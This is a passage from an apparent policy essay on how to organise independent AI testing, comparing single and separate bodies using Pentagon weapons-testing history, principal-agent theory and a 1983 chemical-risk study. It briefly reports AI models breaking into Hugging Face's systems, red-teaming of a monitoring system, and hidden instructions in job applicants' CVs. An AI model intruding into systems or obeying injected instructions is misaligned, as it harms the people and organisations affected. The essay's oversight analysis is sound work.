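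An AI risk evaluator therefore needs a developmental tester's access and an operational tester's protection. These are hard to combine because engineers may be less open with someone who can publish a bad verdict. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes an arrangement that might provide both. Outside evaluators would work in a developer's offices with the same access as employees who assess risk. They would publish detailed reports at least every quarter, and the developer could redact sensitive information but not unflattering conclusions.

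Early attempts were small. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's monitoring system. That summer METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The investigators could not query the model involved and had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

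### Specifications and buyers

Both ways of matching the tests break down at two points. A weapon has written specifications, and it has one main buyer.

The Army could check the Sergeant York against 163 specifications. Nobody can write such a list for a general-purpose model, because its users keep finding new things to do with it. Some developers publish principles for how a model should behave, but Pistillo and Stix point out that a model can follow its developer's principles and still conflict with the aims of a government agency that uses it. Developmental testing therefore has no standard to measure a model against, and operational testing has no typical user to plan around, since the user might be a nurse, a programmer or a schoolchild.

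*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) suggests testing a particular service instead of a model in general. The tester would record the version, the users, the connected tools and whatever the test left out. The finding would not carry over to another workplace or a later version. The same model might screen job applicants in one office and draft emails in another, and only the first use might need an outside evaluation.

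If they are right, no single body can test fitness for use for everyone. A central body can do more of the testing for dangerous capabilities, since an attacker can choose the setting that suits the model best. This is a reason to divide testing between one central body and many local testers, unlike the Pentagon's arrangement of two offices. But the central body would miss dangers that arise only from a customer's own setup, such as a hiring tool's access to personnel files.

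The Pentagon can refuse to buy a weapon in quantity, but AI models have many buyers, and a hospital that turns one down cannot keep it from other customers. The victims of an AI-assisted cyberattack may never have bought a model at all. Buyers have reason to pay for fitness tests but much less reason to pay for tests of harm to strangers. This strengthens the case for public money and legal protection for risk evaluators.

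The market won't ensure fitness for use either. A rejected job applicant did not choose the hiring tool, and a small clinic cannot afford a long trial. Kalkar and colleagues add that organisations using other companies' models rarely get the information they need from developers to test them.

### Arguments for separate bodies

People who want a product released tend to judge it favourably. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) compares AI developers that evaluate their own products to companies that audit their own accounts. The Army's evaluations of the Sergeant York became more favourable as they moved up the hierarchy, although the Pentagon gave an innocent explanation. This bias is a good reason to keep both risk evaluators and fitness-for-use testers independent of the developer, but it is a reason to separate them from each other only if one of them also wants the product released.

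Fitness testers sometimes face pressure from users who want a new system quickly. A body that helps hospitals adopt AI will hear from hospitals that are impatient for the next model, just as the Air Force's flying commands wanted their new aircraft when they ran the operational tests. Such a body would be a bad place to put risk evaluators. Consulting causes a similar problem. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which reports on a workshop, warns against letting an organisation provide services to a developer and later audit the same model. That warning would apply to a fitness tester who spent months helping a developer improve a medical assistant and then evaluated its risks.

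Still, without creating a second body, a government could ban a testing body from promoting AI or advising developers. Some conflicts of interest would also remain after any reorganisation, because they belong to individuals. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that many experts on advanced AI own shares in the companies that build it, and recommends that lead auditors own no shares in the company they audit.

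There is also an economic argument, which applies even if nobody has a stake in the release. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied an employee who divides limited attention among several tasks. The employer cannot see effort directly, only a score for each task that partly depends on luck, and pays a fixed wage plus a bonus for each score. If the tasks compete only for the employee's total attention, the employee adds hours to a task until

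α × μ′ = C′

where α is the bonus per point, μ′ is the number of points an extra hour earns, and C′ is what that hour costs the employee in effort. An employee with two tasks will attend to both only if the last hour on each earns the same.

Bonuses also expose the employee to luck. If a score has a random error with variance σ², the bonus imposes a cost of ½rα²σ², where r measures how much the employee dislikes risk. A large bonus on a hard-to-measure task is therefore expensive. But if the employer pays a large bonus only on the easy-to-measure task, the employee will neglect the other. Holmstrom and Milgrom give the example of teachers who are paid for their pupils' test scores and spend less time encouraging curiosity.

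They found two remedies. Sometimes the employer should pay a flat wage with no bonus. An employer with two equally able employees can also give one the easily measured tasks and the other the hard-to-measure tasks, and offer stronger bonuses to the first.

A testing body faces a similar problem with its budget and reputation. Legislators can count the models it has scored, but they can't easily judge a month spent looking for a danger nobody has listed. In the V-22 programme, everyone could see the schedule slipping, but few noticed that some handling tests had been dropped.

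However, Holmstrom and Milgrom's result favours separating tasks by how easy they are to measure, not by whether they test risk or fitness. Risk evaluation and fitness testing each include some tasks that are easy to measure and some that are hard. Testers can count the browser flaws a model exploits and the clinical questions it answers correctly. They can't easily score a search for unexpected kinds of misuse, or a month of watching tired doctors use an assistant. Taken literally, the theory would have one office run the benchmarks for both risk and fitness, and another run the investigations.

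A single body could also use the other remedy by paying fixed salaries and reserving part of its budget for open-ended work. Holmstrom and Milgrom warned that their model exaggerates an employer's freedom to separate tasks. A factory, for example, cannot always make one worker responsible for the quantity of its output and another for the quality.

Secrecy is a more practical reason for separation. Fitness testers have to publish, because a hospital can't use results it hasn't seen, while risk evaluators may need to hide their questions and some of their findings. The NSA's classified cyber tests and NIST's public leaderboard would be awkward to run as one programme. Yet the Pentagon's operational test office has long written both classified and unclassified reports. And if a separate agency does the secret work, a civilian department might buy a model without learning what the NSA knows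 about it. Secrecy clearly justifies locked rooms and security clearances, but it is a weaker reason to create a second institution.

The two kinds of testing also require different skills, but one organisation can employ both virologists and people who know how a hospital ward works, and CAISI covered both danger and performance in its DeepSeek report. Separate teams within one organisation may be enough unless one profession runs it and underfunds the other. That could easily happen, because a possible cyberattack usually sounds more urgent than an AI medical assistant that performs poorly.

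### Arguments against separation

Two bodies may each assume that the other has dealt with a hazard, as the V-22's testers did with fast descents. In AI, the risk from instructions hidden in a job applicant's CV could go untested for the same reason.

A single organisation can miss hazards too, as Boeing's own laboratory did with the V-22's software flaw. Supporters of separation could call for a written handover that names an owner for every known hazard. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, in which each task should be one person's responsibility, gives this idea some support. But a handover cannot cover a hazard that nobody has noticed, and someone with authority over both bodies would have to enforce the handover.

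Separation may also weaken whichever body has less protection. Developmental testing lacked the legal protection that operational testing had, and it declined, though staff cuts and looser contracts caused much of the decline. Legislators could avoid repeating this with AI by giving both bodies their own budgets and a duty to report. That might not be enough, since the operational test office lost half its staff in 2025 despite its legal protection.

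If the two kinds of testing were separated in AI, fitness-for-use testing would probably be the one neglected. Kalkar and colleagues reviewed American laws and bills on independent verification organisations, licensed outside bodies that would check AI systems against set requirements. They found that the measures concentrate on leading developers and catastrophic risks. The Illinois law requires audits of the largest developers, and the FRONTIER AI Act, a bill introduced in July 2026, would require licensed bodies to assess those developers every six months. In September 2026 California passed a law to give such bodies official recognition, but it does not require anyone to hire them.

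The EU has also postponed its rules for hiring tools and other high-risk systems while enforcing those for the most powerful models. Legislators made these choices without creating two rival testing bodies, so separating risk evaluation from fitness-for-use testing cannot have caused them. But separation would make it easier to fund one body and neglect the other.

A shortage of experts makes this worse. The Defense Science Board reported high turnover among military testers and trouble hiring them, and found that the people who run the test ranges cannot earn the professional credentials open to other testers. AI auditing is a younger field with fewer established methods. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) cites surveys showing that auditors lacked shared standards and tools and that the work was concentrated in well-resourced places.

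Separate bodies for risk evaluation and fitness-for-use testing would compete for statisticians, security staff and engineers who know how to set up a capable model properly. They would mostly need different subject experts, since a virologist who could help evaluate risks would not be the right person to observe a hospital ward.

Finally, a single finding may bear on both risk and fitness for use. Under the Pentagon definition that Pistillo and Stix quote, a reliable model will "dependably do well what it is designed to do" and also avoid undesirable behaviour. GPT-6.1 Astra failed on both counts, and two separate bodies might each have investigated the same fault.

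Sharing records would remove much of the duplication. Many findings also matter only to risk evaluation or only to fitness-for-use testing. A hospital learns little about a model's usefulness from whether it knows how to grow a virus, and a long-winded answer is annoying but harmless. The disadvantage of separation depends on how many serious faults resemble those of GPT-6.1 Astra. That number will probably grow as people let AI agents do more work unsupervised.

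### The 1983 study of chemical risks

American regulators faced a related argument over chemicals in the late 1970s. Critics suspected agencies of exaggerating a chemical's danger when they wanted to restrict it and playing it down when they did not. Some wanted to take the job of assessing the science away from the agencies. One bill in Congress would have created a National Science Council whose decisions on disputed scientific questions would have bound the regulators.

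Congress asked for a study of the idea, and the National Research Council published it as *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983). A committee of scientists, lawyers and others compared agencies that assessed and regulated risks in one office, split those jobs between internal offices, relied on outside assessors, or had scientific panels review their work.

*Organizational Arrangements for Risk Assessment*, a chapter by the National Academies committee, includes some cases that are awkward for supporters of separation. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which writes workplace safety rules, tried to have one office assess cancer risks and another draft the rules, but it had so few staff that the same people did both. OSHA was also supposed to base its rules on the work of a separate research institute. As it gained more scientists, and after a court told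 it to review the studies itself, it started making its own assessments, which left the government with two organisations doing similar work.

The committee found no evidence that "one particular structure produced risk assessments of superior quality and integrity". It recognised that separation could cause delays and make it harder for assessors and regulators to talk to each other. It thought the main problem was missing data about the chemicals, which a reorganisation would not supply.

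In its final chapter, *Recommendations*, the National Academies committee told agencies to keep assessment and regulation distinct, though not necessarily in different buildings. An agency should write a full assessment before deciding what to do, and independent scientists should review it in writing while the agency can still change course. They should also be able to review decisions not to regulate, which can affect just as many people.

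This last recommendation would be useful in AI. When a developer skips an outside test under the EU's code of practice, an independent reviewer could check the developer's reasons for much less than a full test would cost.

The parallel with AI testing is only partial. The committee was asking whether the people who assess a risk should work apart from the people who decide what to do about it, whereas risk evaluators and fitness testers are both assessors. A closer AI equivalent would be to separate a company's testers from the executives who approve a release. The committee also had little data and relied heavily on its members' experience, as the Defense Science Board did four decades later. Even so, it is striking that two expert groups studying very different hazards both preferred better procedures to reorganisation.

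### Four designs

A government that wanted both kinds of AI test could organise them in at least four ways:

| Design | Nearest example | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One body | The Army's merged test command | One team can see all the evidence | No second opinion, and one budget cut or political order affects everything |
| Two bodies with separate facilities | No close example among the weapons | A faulty tool misleads only one body | Highest cost, for developers as well as governments |
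| Two bodies that share facilities but judge alone | The F-35 simulator | A second opinion at lower cost | Both may believe the same wrong result |
| Testers under an independent overseer | The Pentagon's operational test office | Someone can demand a missing test and report a bad result | The overseer depends on staff, access and other people's tests |

Having one body do both risk evaluation and fitness-for-use testing makes most sense where money is short. CAISSI has $10 million a year, and splitting that between two organisations would leave each with very little. A single body is also well placed to notice faults that are both dangerous and bad for users.

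The Pentagon cannot afford separate test facilities, since it cannot maintain the ranges it already has. Separate facilities would cost less in AI, because two bodies can each write their own questions and run the same model on different computers. The main burden would be deep access to unreleased models. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that hosting evaluators takes up a developer's staff time and exposes its secrets, and a second set of evaluators would add to both.

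Sharing facilities avoids some of this expense but leaves testers dependent on whoever runs them. Testers can partly solve this by learning to use the equipment themselves. In the tests of a new radar for the AWACS surveillance aircraft, which GAO studied in 1997, the operational test office insisted on training military staff to run the contractor's system for extracting data, so the contractor no longer handled the results.

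An overseer can be added to any of the other designs. The operational test office often used its power over test plans to replace an easy question with a harder one. For example, the Navy proposed to test a new assault ship, the LPD-17, by sailing it and operating some landing craft. The office made the Navy plan a full-scale landing with aircraft, equipment and troops. For a radar jammer on the F-14D fighter, the Navy wanted to check that the device worked with the aircraft's electronics. The office insisted on testing whether it helped the aircraft survive, which took another 18 flights.

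Like weapons testers, AI testers are tempted to settle for the easier question. An overseer could tell a hospital that a benchmark of clinical questions cannot replace a trial on a ward, or tell a developer to repeat a test with the model's refusals switched off. It could also require a risk evaluator and a fitness tester to agree in writing on who will examine an assistant's access to email.

It would be harder to give an AI overseer the same authority. The Pentagon's Director can report to a Secretary who controls the purchase, and Congress can make that report a condition of full-rate production, but no single official buys AI for everyone. Requiring an overseer to approve test plans before any developer could release a model would amount to licensing, which President Trump's 2026 order rules out. Without a new law, an American overseer would be limited to models that developers volunteered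 or that the government wanted to buy. The Pentagon's experience with the M1A2 tank and the C-17 also shows that buyers may go ahead with a purchase after a bad report.

### How much a second tester helps

Whether to separate or share facilities depends partly on how often two testers would make the same mistake. The following example uses invented figures.

If two testers each miss the same hazard 28% of the time and their errors are independent, both will miss it about 7.8% of the time (0.28 × 0.28).

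Now suppose they share a simulator that hides the hazard 10% of the time. When the simulator works properly, each tester still misses the hazard 20% of the time. Each tester's overall miss rate is the same as before, since 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.20 = 28%. But the chance that both miss it is now

0.10 + 0.90 × 0.20 × 0.20 = 13.6%

Out of 1,000 such hazards, the pair would miss about 136 with the shared simulator and 78 with independent errors. A second tester is still worth having, because one tester alone would miss 280. But adding more testers who share the simulator would help little. A third would reduce the misses only to about 107, compared with 22 if errors were independent, and no number of testers sharing the simulator could reduce them below 100.

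Separate facilities are not automatically the better choice. If splitting the money gave each tester worse equipment, and each then missed the hazard 37% of the time, both would miss it 13.7% of the time and the split would have gained nothing. Repairing the shared simulator might be cheaper. If the repaired simulator hid the hazard only 5% of the time, both testers would miss it 8.8% of the time, nearly as good as full independence.

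Separate equipment also doesn't guarantee independent errors. Two F-35 simulators would have relied on the same intelligence about enemy radars, and two AI testers may use the same published benchmark or have learned their methods at the same company. Choosing testers with different backgrounds may help. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) argues that evaluators from varied backgrounds, institutions and disciplines are better at finding blind spots.

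The example seems to conflict with Holmstrom and Milgrom's finding that each task should have one owner. But their model treats an hour of one employee's attention as a perfect substitute for an hour of another's, so it leaves out the benefit of a second person catching what the first missed. One tester can be responsible for a hazard while another checks the work.

All these figures assume that both testers were looking for the hazard and could detect it, but risk evaluators and fitness testers often test for different things. If only the risk evaluator checks whether a model can break into a hospital's network, the chance of missing the danger stays at 28%, however carefully the fitness tester studies the model's medical advice. Multiplying the two miss rates would then understate that chance. To get the benefit of a second look, both bodies would have to deliberately test for the hazards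 that matter most.
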